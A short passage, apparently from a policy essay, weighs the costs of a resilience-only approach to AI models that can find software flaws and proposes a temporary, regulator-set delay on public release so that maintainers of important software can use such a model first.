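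A policy of resilience alone may also be unfair, because hospitals, banks and small utilities would have to pay to protect themselves from a product that somebody else profits from. A rural hospital may have no security staff. Governments could charge developers for the cost, but that would require a separate law.

A temporary presumption could combine the two approaches. When a model showed a new ability to find software flaws, a regulator could delay its public release for, say, three months and let the companies that maintain important software use it first. The presumption would then expire unless the regulator produced evidence for extending it. It would end earlier if an equally capable model became freely available.
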